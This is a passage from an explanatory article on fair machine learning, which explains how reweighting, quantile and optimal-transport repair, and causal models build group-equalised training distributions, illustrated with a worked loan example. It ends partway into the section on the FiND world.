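# Equalised counterfactual distributions in fair machine learning: removing group differences from training data

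## What is an equalised distribution, and why train on one?

An equalised distribution is a probability distribution constructed to remove chosen differences between protected groups. It is used in fair machine learning, the field that studies discrimination by automated decision systems. If a lender trains a model on its past loans, the model reflects any gaps in savings or repayment between black and white borrowers, or between women and men. The lender can instead train on data constructed without those gaps. Demographers and economists have used the same construction for much longer, mostly to explain gaps rather than remove them.

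Some notation helps. The letter A stands for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not depend. X stands for the other features on record, such as savings or education, and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of A, X and Y gives the share of the population that falls under each combination of values, and it always factors into three parts:

P(A, X, Y) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A)

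P(A) is the relative size of each group. P(X | A) is a group's composition, or how features such as savings and education are distributed within it. P(Y | X, A) is the outcome relationship, or how the outcome depends on the features within a group. If two groups differ in their average outcome, they must differ in composition, outcome relationship, or both.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender has records on two equally large groups, group A and group B (the values a and b of the attribute A). The records contain only one feature, savings, which is either high or low.

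| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high savings | 60% | 30% |
| Repayment among people with high savings | 90% | 85% |
| Repayment among people with low savings | 70% | 60% |
| Overall repayment | 82% | 67.5% |

The last row follows from the others. In group A it is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82, and in group B it is 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 60 = 67.5. The gap is 14.5 percentage points.

If group B had group A's composition but kept its own repayment rates, its overall repayment rate would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75%. Composition therefore accounts for 7.5 points of the gap, and 7 points remain. Group A is the reference group here, the one whose distribution the other group has to match.

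The lender could instead have applied group B's composition to group A. Group A would then repay at 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76%, so composition would account for 6 points and the remainder would be 8.5. The two answers differ because high savers repay 25 points more often than low savers in group B, but only 20 points more often in group A. The groups differ by 30 points in their share of high savers, and 30% of 25 is 7.5 while 30% of 20 is 6. Both figures are valid, and collecting more loans would not settle which one to report.

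Equal composition also doesn't make outcomes equal, because people in group B still repay less often than people in group A with the same savings. To close the gap entirely, the lender has to change the relationship between savings and repayment too, for instance by assuming that B's borrowers repay at the same rates as A's borrowers with the same savings. This is a much bolder step because it changes what borrowers did as well as how many of each kind there are.

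### From death rates to training data

This arithmetic dates from 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their mix of ages, sexes and races and a part due to different death rates within each category. Her two-part formula avoids choosing a reference group by averaging (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). It multiplies the difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and the difference in rates by the average of their compositions. For the loans, this gives 6.75 points for composition and 7.75 for repayment rates. The averaging is only a convention, since 6.75 is the midpoint of 6 and 7.5, the composition figures obtained by using each group in turn as the reference. Kitagawa also had a three-part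 version with an interaction term. Measured from group B, the loan gap is then 7.5 points for composition plus 8.5 for repayment rates, minus 1.5 that the first two figures count twice.

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each developed a regression version in 1973, unaware of each other's work and of Kitagawa's. They fitted separate wage equations for a high-wage and a low-wage group. Differences in average characteristics account for part of the wage gap, and differences in the coefficients, which represent what the market pays for each characteristic, account for the rest. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this method and Kitagawa's give identical results when the outcome is binary, the features are categories, the regression is ordinary least squares and both methods use the same reference. The loan example meets these conditions.

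The method has a reference problem, because measuring pay discrimination requires knowing how a market without discrimination would pay people. Oaxaca (1977), in *The Persistence of Male-Female Earnings Differentials*, conceded that nobody knows this and assumed that everyone would be paid as men were. He reasoned that Congress had passed the equal pay and civil rights laws of 1963 and 1964 to raise the earnings of women and minorities, not to lower those of white men. He also conceded that differences in characteristics themselves reflect discrimination, through upbringing and unequal access to education, but he took the characteristics as given because his subject was the labour market. This second concession matters even more for machine learning, because a modeller who equalises composition has decided not to take the characteristics as given.

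DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, extended this approach from averages to whole distributions. They only had to reweight the 1988 sample to estimate how American wages that year would have been distributed if workers had kept their 1979 attributes. Their simplest example uses men with twelve years of schooling and ten to thirty years of experience, of whom 35% were union members in 1988 and 47% in 1979. Restoring the 1979 share shifts their 1988 wage distribution upwards, though by less and less towards the top. DiNardo and colleagues warned that the method ignores general equilibrium effects (a change in unionisation might alter the wages of everyone else) and that the results depend on the order in which one equalises several factors.

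The weights have a simple form. In *Decomposition of gender wage inequalities through calibration*, an application to Swiss earnings data, the weight that gives women the characteristics of men is

ψ(x) = [P(man | x) / P(man)] / [P(woman | x) / P(woman)]

so that women whose characteristics are commoner among men count for more. In the loan example each high saver in group B gets a weight of 2 and each low saver a weight of 4/7. Three hundred high savers and seven hundred low savers then count as six hundred and four hundred, which is the composition of group A.

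Because a reweighted sample is still a sample, a modeller can train a machine learning model on it, just as an economist can compute an average or a Gini coefficient from it.

### Two views of the recorded data

Whether a modeller should train on an equalised distribution depends on how accurately the records measure what matters to the decision. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three spaces involved in a decision. The construct space contains the qualities that the decision-maker cares about, such as a college applicant's grit. The observed space contains measurements of those qualities, such as a score on a survey about grit. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or refusal. Nobody has access to the construct space, so anyone who wants to show that a decision is fair has to assume something about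 that space.

One assumption is "what you see is what you get". Formally, the distance between any two people in the observed space differs from their distance in the construct space by at most a small amount ε. Applicants with similar records are then similar themselves, so a procedure that treats similar records similarly is fair to individuals. A lender who makes this assumption accepts the 60% and 30% in the loan example as accurate.

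The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues require the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to be below ε. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Under this assumption, any large gap between groups in the records must come from the way the records arose. They call this structural bias, meaning that observation distorts the relations between groups more than the relations within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African-American test takers.

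On a second reading of "we're all equal", the groups may well differ, but the decision should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the justification differs. In the loan example, the bank records balances quite accurately, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference between 60% and 30%. A lender who equalises savings might believe that savings are a poor proxy for reliability, and a poorer one in group B. This is a factual claim and could be false. Or the lender might hold that inherited wealth should not count towards a loan, which is a moral view that no data could refute.

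Each assumption supports different methods. Friedler and colleagues prove that if "we're all equal" is true, a procedure that gives all groups similar decisions does not discriminate. If it is false and one group is better at the task, the same procedure discriminates against that group by giving its members worse decisions than their abilities warrant. Even when there is reason to doubt the records, the groups may not be equal, because structural bias can add to a real difference. If 10 of the 30 points between the groups' savings reflected something a lender may legitimately consider, full equalisation would remove too much of the gap, and the recorded data would not reveal the error.

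### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Neither worldview explains how the gap arose, so researchers use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables are assumed to directly affect which others. A missing arrow is also an assumption, that one variable has no direct effect on another. In the loan example, the graph has arrows from group to savings, from savings to repayment, and directly from group to repayment. Savings are then a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the outcome.

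A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. In lending, age might be a confounder of savings and repayment. Older borrowers have had longer to save and may also have steadier incomes, so savings would correlate with repayment even if having savings didn't help anyone repay.

Confounding can hide a difference as well as create one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. Overall, it fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes started the year weak or strong. But the school's neighbourhood affects both the class's starting level and the decision to fire. In rich neighbourhoods, the system fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and under 7% of those with strong ones. The overall rates hide this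 difference because few classes in rich neighbourhoods start out weak.

Makhlouf and colleagues expose the problem by computing the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value for everyone and removes the arrows that normally lead into it in the causal graph. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes and 4.4% if they all had strong ones. P(Y | do(A = a)) denotes the distribution of Y under such an intervention, whereas P(Y | A = a) describes only the people who happen to have the value a.

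A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to particular people, given what did happen to them. It requires a structural causal model, which is a causal graph plus equations and noise terms that generate each variable from its causes. For savings in the loan example, suppose each person draws a random number U between 0 and 1. People in group A have high savings if U is below 0.6, and people in group B if U is below 0.3. Someone in group B with low savings must therefore have a U of at least 0.3. If that person had belonged to group A with the same U, their chance of high savings would have been the probability that U is below 0.6 given that it is at least 0.3, which is 3/7, or about 43%.

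In a slightly different model, each person draws two independent numbers, one that determines their savings in group A and one that determines their savings in group B. The graph and the data are the same as before, with 60% high savers in group A and 30% in group B. But the probability that our borrower would have high savings in group A is now 60%, because their low savings in group B no longer carry any information about their savings in group A.

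This is a failure of identification. Identifying a causal quantity means showing that it can be computed from observable data under stated assumptions. If two models have the same graph and produce the same data but give different values for the quantity, the graph and the data do not identify it, and anyone who reports a value has added an assumption.

The same caution applies to the 75% that group B reaches with the composition of group A. Calculating this figure requires no causal assumptions, but using it to forecast what would happen if someone raised savings in group B requires at least the assumption that nothing like age confounds the relationship between savings and repayment. Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, note that the decompositions of Kitagawa, Blinder and Oaxaca are not designed to answer causal questions. Their results have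 a causal meaning only if the measured variables account for all confounding within each group and the regression has the right form. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, contrast statistical decomposition with causal decomposition, in which the analyst starts from an explicit intervention on one factor and states such assumptions openly.

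### Three fairness metrics

Researchers usually judge the fairness of a model's predictions, Ŷ, by comparing groups. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A), to be the same in both groups. Equalised odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Among people who will repay a loan, for example, the model should approve the same share of each group, and likewise among people who will not. Predictive parity requires a positive prediction to be equally likely to be correct in each group.

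Suppose the lender predicts repayment for everyone with high savings and for nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B as recorded | Group B with the composition of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| True-positive rate | 65.9% | 37.8% | 68.0% |
| False-positive rate | 33.3% | 13.8% | 36.0% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The rule fails all three metrics on the recorded data. Equalising composition produces demographic parity and brings the error rates close together, but positive predictions are still correct less often in group B because the relationship between features and outcome in that group has not changed.

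A different rule would not fully help. Under the impossibility theorem, restated in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025), no predictor can have equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates and predictive parity together unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. A base rate is the overall frequency of the outcome, and here the base rates are still 82% and 75%. If the lender also gives group B the repayment rates of group A, the two groups become identical in every respect on record, and any predictor computed from savings satisfies all three metrics. Leininger and colleagues make this argument for what they call the FiND ("fictitious and normatively desired") world, in which protected attributes do not affect the outcome. The argument is sound, but the predictor satisfies all three metrics only because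 somebody has built a distribution in which the groups do not differ.

### The common procedure

The methods differ in technique but follow the same procedure. The modeller chooses what should be equal across groups, builds a distribution in which it is equal, and then fits a model to that distribution or measures an outcome under it.

The lender first chooses which features to equalise and which reference group to use. It might equalise only savings, or repayment too, and it might make group B look like group A or move both groups towards some average. It can then build the distribution by reweighting people, as DiNardo and colleagues did, by changing the recorded savings of individual borrowers, or by writing down a structural causal model and generating data from it with the effect of group membership removed.

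The model's predictions depend heavily on these earlier choices, even in an example this small. A model that uses savings but not group, fitted to the recorded data, predicts repayment rates of 88.3% for high savers and 63.6% for low savers, which are the averages over both groups. If the lender reweights group B to match the composition of group A, the predictions become 87.5% and 65%. The change is small because reweighting alters only how much each group contributes to the two averages. If the lender also replaces B's repayment rates with A's, the predictions rise to 90% and 70%, the rates recorded for group A.

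## How can groups be made alike without a causal model?

A lender can make two groups alike without a theory of why they differ. It needs only the recorded distributions and a decision about what should match. The least invasive way is to leave every record unchanged and adjust the weight each person gets.

### Weighting people

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, weight people so that the outcome no longer depends on the group. If the two were independent, the share of people with group a and outcome y would be P(a) × P(y). The weight is this expected share divided by the actual one:

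w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

In their worked example, four out of five men who applied for a job were successful, but only two out of five women. If success were independent of sex, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They actually make up 20%, so each of them counts 1.5 times, and by the same calculation each rejected man counts twice.

In the loan example, 74.75% of all borrowers repay, which gives these weights:

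| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| Group B | 1.11 | 0.78 |

Both groups now repay at 74.75%. But the formula ignores savings, so 58% of group A still have high savings, compared with 32% of group B. Because group B has fewer high savers, it can match A's overall rate only if its members appear to repay more often than people in group A with the same savings. High savers now repay at 89% in group B and 85.4% in group A, although in the records the rates are 85% and 90%.

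A model that uses savings alone gives every high saver the same prediction, whatever their group. Fitted to the weighted data, it predicts repayment rates of 86.7% for high savers and 65.1% for low savers. In the original population, its average prediction is 6.5 points higher for group A than for group B, only slightly less than the 7.4-point gap for the model fitted to the recorded data. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction above 75%, the weights change no decisions, because with either model it approves the high savers and refuses everyone else. A model that also uses the group has a gap of only about 1 point, but lenders are often not allowed to use one. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, forbids them to discriminate by race or sex.

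The weights therefore guarantee only that group and outcome are unrelated in the training data. Kamiran and Calders prove nothing about the model's predictions and say only that they are "likely" to discriminate less. They tested this on unaltered data. In an American census data set, the share of people earning over $50,000 is 19.45 points higher among men than among women, and a decision tree fitted to the data had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions. Removing the sex column left the gap at 16.65 points, because other columns carry much of the same information. A variant called preferential sampling duplicates or drops the people closest to the border between a good and a bad prediction, instead of weighting everyone in a cell equally. It reduced the gap to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

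They also tried "massaging", which changes the outcomes themselves. With 1,000 borrowers in each group, the lender would relabel 73 defaulters in group B as repayers and 73 repayers in group A as defaulters, again starting with those closest to the border. Kamiran and Calders call this "rather intrusive" and offer the weights as a gentler alternative.

### Weighting for composition

The weights that DiNardo and colleagues applied to wages equalise the groups' composition, not their outcomes. With group A as the reference, each member of group B is weighted by the share of group A at their savings level divided by the share of group B at that level. High savers in group B get a weight of 2 and low savers 0.57. After weighting, 60% of both groups have high savings, and group B repays at 75%.

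Any model that uses savings alone gives both groups the same average prediction in the weighted population, but not in the original one. The model fitted to these weights predicts 87.5% or 65%, depending on savings. In the original population, the groups still differ by 30 points in their share of high savers, so their average predictions differ by 6.75 points.

Composition weights also require overlap, meaning that every combination of features found in the reference group also occurs in the other group. If some borrowers in group A had savings above $100,000 and nobody in group B did, no set of weights could make group B's savings match group A's.

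Thin overlap is nearly as bad. A standard measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the number of unweighted people who would give an average of about the same precision. In the loan example, the 1,000 people in group B have an effective sample size of 700 after weighting, a modest loss. If only 1% of them had high savings, those ten people would each need a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28. Thin overlap is normal with many features, since twenty yes-or-no features already allow over a million combinations. The Kamiran and Calders weights largely avoid this problem because they depend on only four cells, but for the same reason they leave composition almost unchanged.

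One can also reweight the groups to change their relative sizes. If the lender approves all high savers and group B makes up a share π of the applicants, the overall approval rate is 60% − 30% × π. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when this rate stays constant as π varies. The largest possible change, here 30 points, equals the gap between the groups' approval rates. They train a model by mixing predictors fitted under different weightings, and their fairness guarantee holds over a range of group sizes, so nobody has to know in advance which sizes the model will meet. The guarantee assumes that features and outcomes keep the same distribution within each group, which would probably not hold if the lender opened a branch in a poorer town.

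### Changing recorded values

Weights affect only training. When someone from group B applies for a loan, the model still receives that person's recorded savings, so the lender has to change the model's inputs to equalise predictions for actual applicants.

The usual tool for a single numerical feature is the quantile map:

T(x) = F_ref⁻¹(F_group(x))

F_group(x) is the share of a person's own group with a value of x or less, and F_ref⁻¹ turns that share into the corresponding value in the reference group. Each person gets the same percentile in the reference group as in their own, which is called rank preservation.

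Suppose savings, in thousands of dollars, follow a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 5 in group B, and with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group A. Someone in group B with savings of 45 is one standard deviation above the mean. The same position in group A is 60, so 45 becomes 60. The size of the change depends on a person's original savings x, because the map replaces x with 50 + 2(x − 40). This doubles all differences within group B and leaves anyone who starts below 30 with less than before.

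To conclude that this person would have saved 60 as a member of group A, we would need assumptions beyond the map itself, such as a causal graph to decide which variables to map and in what order.

### Repairing disparate impact

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses quantile maps to move all groups to a common distribution that lies between their original ones. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a selection process can be unlawful because its results differ widely between groups, even if it never refers to group membership. Under the 80% rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a guide, a process is suspect if it selects the minority at less than 80% of the majority's rate.

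A selection process can only have such results if its inputs contain information about the group. Suppose it selects a share β of the minority and 1.25β of the majority, which puts it exactly on the 80% line. Its decisions can be used to predict people's group, with "majority" as the guess for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else. This guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and a share 1 − 1.25β of the majority. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 1/2 − β/8. If nobody can guess the group from the data with an error that low, no process that uses only those data and selects that share of the minority can break the 80% rule.

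Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) show in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that the lowest possible balanced error rate is (1 − d)/2. Here d is the total variation distance between the groups, the largest difference between the probabilities that their two distributions give to any one set of feature values. In the loan example, d is 0.3, the difference in the share of high savers, so the lowest error is 35%. A lender that approves 30% of group B would need this lowest error to be above 46.25%. Approving the high savers does break the rule, since group B's approval rate of 30% is only half the other group's 60%.

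Feldman and colleagues therefore change the features so that they no longer reveal a person's group. At each percentile, they take the median of the groups' values, which with two groups is the midpoint, and give that value to everyone at that percentile of their own group. The resulting distribution has the smallest total Wasserstein distance to the groups' distributions. In their example with invented SAT scores, women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both end up with 625. A woman with 500 points drops to 437.5, which is 187.5 points below the man who had the same original score. Whoever applies the repair also has to know each applicant's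 group.

Full repair can destroy much of what makes the data useful. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome. Full repair by sex lowered it from about 74% to 72% on the census income data, but full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50% on a German credit data set, which is no better than tossing a coin. They also offer partial repair, which moves each value only a fraction λ of the way:

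repaired value = (1 − λ) × recorded value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 1/2, the man with 500 points gets 562.5. This geometric version keeps everyone's rank within their group. A second, combinatorial version moves people part of the way in rank order, choosing among values that occur in the data, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that more of this repair always increases fairness. In their experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

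Partial repair can also fail to hide the group. If everyone in group A had savings of 60 and everyone in group B had 40, a half repair would bring them to 55 and 45, and a model could still identify everyone's group from their savings. Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair, in which the lender fully repairs each person's data with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone. The total variation distance between the groups is then multiplied by 1 − λ, which limits how much any classifier can favour one group.

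### Features with only a few values

Feldman and colleagues repair only numerical features. If savings are recorded only as high or low, the low savers in group B have no individual percentiles to match, because they are all tied across the bottom 70%. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) breaks such ties at random. If group A is the reference, each low saver in group B draws a percentile between 0 and 70. Group A's low savers fill the bottom 40%, so anyone who draws more than 40 becomes a high saver. The chance of this is 3/7, or about 43%. The structural causal model in which one random number determined a person's savings in both groups gave the same figure, because it also preserved ranks.

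The repair makes 60% of group B high savers but does not change who repaid. The borrowers it reclassified from low to high savers still repay at the low savers' rate of 60%, which lowers the repayment rate among all of B's high savers from 85% to 72.5%. The table compares the repair with the two kinds of weights.

| | As recorded | Kamiran and Calders weights | Composition weights | Changed savings |
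|---|---|---|---|---|
| High savings in A and B | 60%, 30% | 58%, 32% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| Repayment in A and B | 82%, 67.5% | 74.75%, 74.75% | 82%, 75% | 82%, 67.5% |
| Repayment among B's high savers | 85% | 89% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Gap in average prediction among actual applicants | 7.4 points | 6.5 points | 6.75 points | 0 points |

The gap disappears only if the lender also changes the savings of new applicants before the model scores them. If it changes only the training data, a gap of 4.9 points remains. A lender that approves high savers will also lose more money in group B than it expected from its records, because some of the people it now counts as high savers have low savings.

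### Several features at once

Repairing each feature separately can miss group differences in how features are correlated. Suppose half of each group has high savings and half has high income, but in group A these are the same people, while in group B nobody has both. Each feature on its own already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. A lender that requires both will still approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

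Johndrow and Lum solve this by repairing the features in sequence. They adjust the first feature for group, the second for group and the repaired first feature, the third for group and both repaired features, and so on. At each step, a person's new value reflects where their recorded value ranks among people of the same group with the same repaired features so far. The repaired features are jointly independent of group. The method also removes the associations between features, which is not necessary for making the groups alike. The features can be repaired in any order without losing independence from group, but the order affects the values individuals receive.

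Johndrow and Lum applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. They removed information about race from age, sex and four variables counting earlier offences, then predicted re-arrest within two years. Because the random draws affect individuals, they averaged over 50 repaired data sets. The distributions of predicted risk became nearly identical across races. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested above one who was not, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71.

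After the repair, the false-positive rate fell from 24% to 18% for African-American defendants but rose from 13% to 22% for white defendants. Predictive parity got worse, because the share of positive predictions that were correct rose from 71% to 75% for African-American defendants and fell from 67% to 63% for white defendants. Johndrow and Lum give these comparisons little weight because they consider re-arrest a racially biased record of reoffending. They argue that, without good evidence of how much the races really differ, one should assume no difference. Friedler and colleagues call this the "we're all equal" assumption, and the repair is only as justified as the assumption is.

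Optimal transport repairs all the features together. With one feature, the quantile map turns one distribution into another while minimising the average squared distance that people's values move. Several features have no natural ranking, but a way to minimise this distance still exists and can be computed. Del Barrio and colleagues use it to move each group to the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the groups.

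If the repaired features have the same distribution in every group, every classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity, including classifiers trained later to predict something else. This is the strongest guarantee that any of these methods offers, but it holds only if the classifier does not receive the group or the original features, new applicants go through the same repair, and the estimated distributions are accurate. The guarantee covers only demographic parity. Error rates may still differ between groups because the repair does not change the outcomes.

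The target barycentre can lie anywhere on a path ν_t, which runs from one group's distribution at t = 0 to the other's at t = 1. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) recommends t = 0.5, a common choice, because it imposes the same expected cost on both groups. A lender that wanted to leave group A's records unchanged would instead choose A's end of the path.

The lender has to estimate the transport from a sample. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* estimates it from a small research data set and applies it to a large archive. Because some subgroups may have too few members for this, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) fits a flexible model to each subgroup before computing the transport. A transport computed from a sample covers only the people in it, so *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased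 data* (2025) extends the repair to others by interpolating smoothly between those people. It also restates a 2019 theorem by Gordaliza and colleagues that limits the loss of accuracy. The best classifier on repaired data makes more errors than the best classifier on the original data and group, but the increase is at most a constant times a measure of how far the groups lie from the barycentre. Repair therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the groups were already similar.

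### Limiting what happens to individuals

Transport keeps the average change small, but some people's records may still change a great deal. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, put explicit limits on this. They look for a random rule that turns each person's features and outcome (X, Y) into new ones (X′, Y′). The rule has to

- keep the new distribution of X′ and Y′ as close as possible to the recorded one,
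- bring each group's outcome rate within a factor of 1 ± ε of a target rate, or of every other group's rate,
- and keep the expected change to each person's record below a limit c, where the modeller decides how much each kind of change counts.

The first of these is the objective and the other two are constraints. Without the limit on individual changes, replacing each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population would solve the problem perfectly. The distribution would stay the same and the groups would be equal, but each person's prediction would have nothing to do with them.

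Calmon and colleagues applied this to about 5,000 of the Broward County records, with ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5. They set a prohibitive penalty for recording someone as a reoffender who had not reoffended, and a small penalty for the reverse. The recorded reoffending rate fell from 59.3% to 40.4% for African-American men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men. It stayed at 39.3% for African-American women and 36.7% for white women. The new rate for men is 10% above the rate for white women, the maximum allowed when ε = 0.1. For young African-American men who had reoffended, the most common change was to record that they had not. The limits set by ε and c can also conflict. With c = 0.25, no solution existed once ε fell to about 0.2.

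New applicants have no outcome yet, so the lender transforms only their features, averaging over the outcomes they might have. The guarantee then covers only the rate of positive predictions, and it holds for a model that accurately predicts Y′ from the transformed features and the group. If the model may not use the group, Y′ must also depend on the group only through X′, a condition that makes the optimisation much harder to solve. Unlike full repair, the method offers no protection against other models, since X′ may still reveal the group.

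### Repairing a model that nobody can retrain

A hospital that buys a prediction model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it or even see its training data. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) take the model as given and look for the feature distribution in the disadvantaged group that would minimise a chosen fairness gap. They call this a counterfactual distribution. Economists use the same term for a distribution of outcomes, such as the wages young workers would earn with older workers' qualifications.

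Giving the disadvantaged group the same composition as the advantaged group can widen the gap between them, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. A model approves everyone who has a certain feature, and its false-positive rate is 25.1 points higher in the disadvantaged group. Copying the advantaged group's composition widens the gap to 43.6 points, because people who have this feature but lack a second one go from 2% to 45% of the disadvantaged group. Only 12% of these people have a good outcome, compared with 73% in the advantaged group, so the model wrongly approves most of them. A distribution in which they make up 9% of the disadvantaged group closes the gap.

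To find such a distribution, Wang and colleagues start from the recorded one and adjust it in small steps. At each step they calculate how the gap would change if people with given features became slightly more common, then shift weight in the direction that reduces it fastest. For demographic parity, they give more weight to people whom the model approves. The calculation requires a sample from the population where the model is in use. They then use optimal transport to turn the result into changes to individual inputs, for the disadvantaged group only.

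The guarantee applies to only one model and one fairness metric, so a replacement model would need a new repair. The method also works as a diagnostic. Wang and colleagues prove that if a gap remains even under the best distribution, the relationship between features and outcome must differ between the groups, so changing a group's composition alone cannot close the gap.

### The nearest ideal distribution

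Full repair protects against every possible classifier by making the groups' features identical. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) consider this excessive, since a lender will normally use a model that predicts well. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it is exactly fair, however its different kinds of mistake are weighted. A bank that loses far more from a default than from turning away a good customer will set a higher cut-off than one that doesn't, and both banks' classifiers must be fair.

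For a single feature with a normal distribution among repayers and among defaulters in each group, Sharma and colleagues give an exact condition. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation for the repayers in a group, and μ₀ and σ₀ those for its defaulters. The distribution is ideal for equal opportunity, which means equal true-positive rates, if and only if these three quantities are the same in both groups:

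(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₁,  σ₁ / σ₀,  and  P(Y = 1 | A) / P(Y = 0 | A)

The feature must separate repayers from defaulters equally well in each group, and the groups must repay at the same rate. These two conditions also ensure demographic parity and equalised odds. The Kamiran and Calders weights already equalise repayment rates, so one can treat this method as a second stage after theirs.

The condition doesn't require the groups to have similar savings. Suppose half of each group repays. In group A, repayers have average savings of 60 and defaulters 40, with a standard deviation of 10. In group B, the averages are 30 and 20, with a standard deviation of 5. Repayers are two standard deviations above defaulters in both groups, so the distribution is ideal. The most accurate classifier uses a cut-off of 50 for group A and 25 for group B, and approves 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters in each. But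 it can apply these cut-offs only if it has access to each applicant's group. A lender limited to a single cut-off of 40 would approve 98% of repayers in group A and 2% in group B.

If the recorded distribution is not ideal, Sharma and colleagues search for the nearest ideal one, measuring distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The problem is convex, so it can be solved efficiently, when the groups already repay at equal rates and only the disadvantaged group's features may change. It is not convex when every group may change, and in that case, for a single feature, they search over a grid of values. They also apply the method to the internal representations of language models.

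The classifier is exactly fair on the ideal distribution, but applicants still come from the recorded one, so it is not exactly fair to them. Sharma and colleagues prove that its gap in true-positive rates on the recorded distribution is at most √(8D), where D is the divergence between the two distributions. This bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 28 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap below 3 points requires a divergence of about 0.0001, which means the recorded distribution was already almost ideal.

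## How does a causal graph turn real data into data where group has no effect?

The repairs described so far let a lender repair features in any order, although the order affects individual borrowers, and the data don't settle whether the outcomes should change too. A correct causal graph determines both. The lender changes every variable that the protected attribute affects, repairing causes before their effects, and leaves all other variables as recorded.

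### The FiND world

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. No two people are equal in every respect, so someone has to decide which respects matter for a given decision. For a loan, what matters might be the applicant's probability of repaying. A lender treats applicants fairly if its decision depends only on this probability and a higher probability never leads to a worse decision.

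But the probability of repayment may itself depend on sex, for instance because women earn less. If society has decided that sex should make no difference, the real probability is the wrong measure. Bothmann and colleagues replace it with the probability the same applicant would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. They remove indirect effects too because they read many current laws as forbidding different treatment based on sex or ethnicity, whatever path the effect takes.

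Nobody can collect data from the FiND world, so the modeller has to approximate it by warping the real data. This means changing the recorded features and outcomes to look as if they came from the FiND world. The model then trains on the warped data.

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) turn this idea into an algorithm and illustrate it with data on German borrowers. The five variables are sex, age, the amount of credit applied for, whether the applicant has only small savings, and whether the loan is a good or a bad risk. They chose the causal graph for illustration and do not claim to have evidence for it.

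| Arrows | Real world | FiND world |
|---|---|---|
| From sex to amount, savings and risk | present | absent |
| From age to amount, savings and risk | present | present |
| From amount and savings to risk | present | present |

Amount and savings are mediators, and age is a confounder. In the real world, the joint distribution factors along the arrows:

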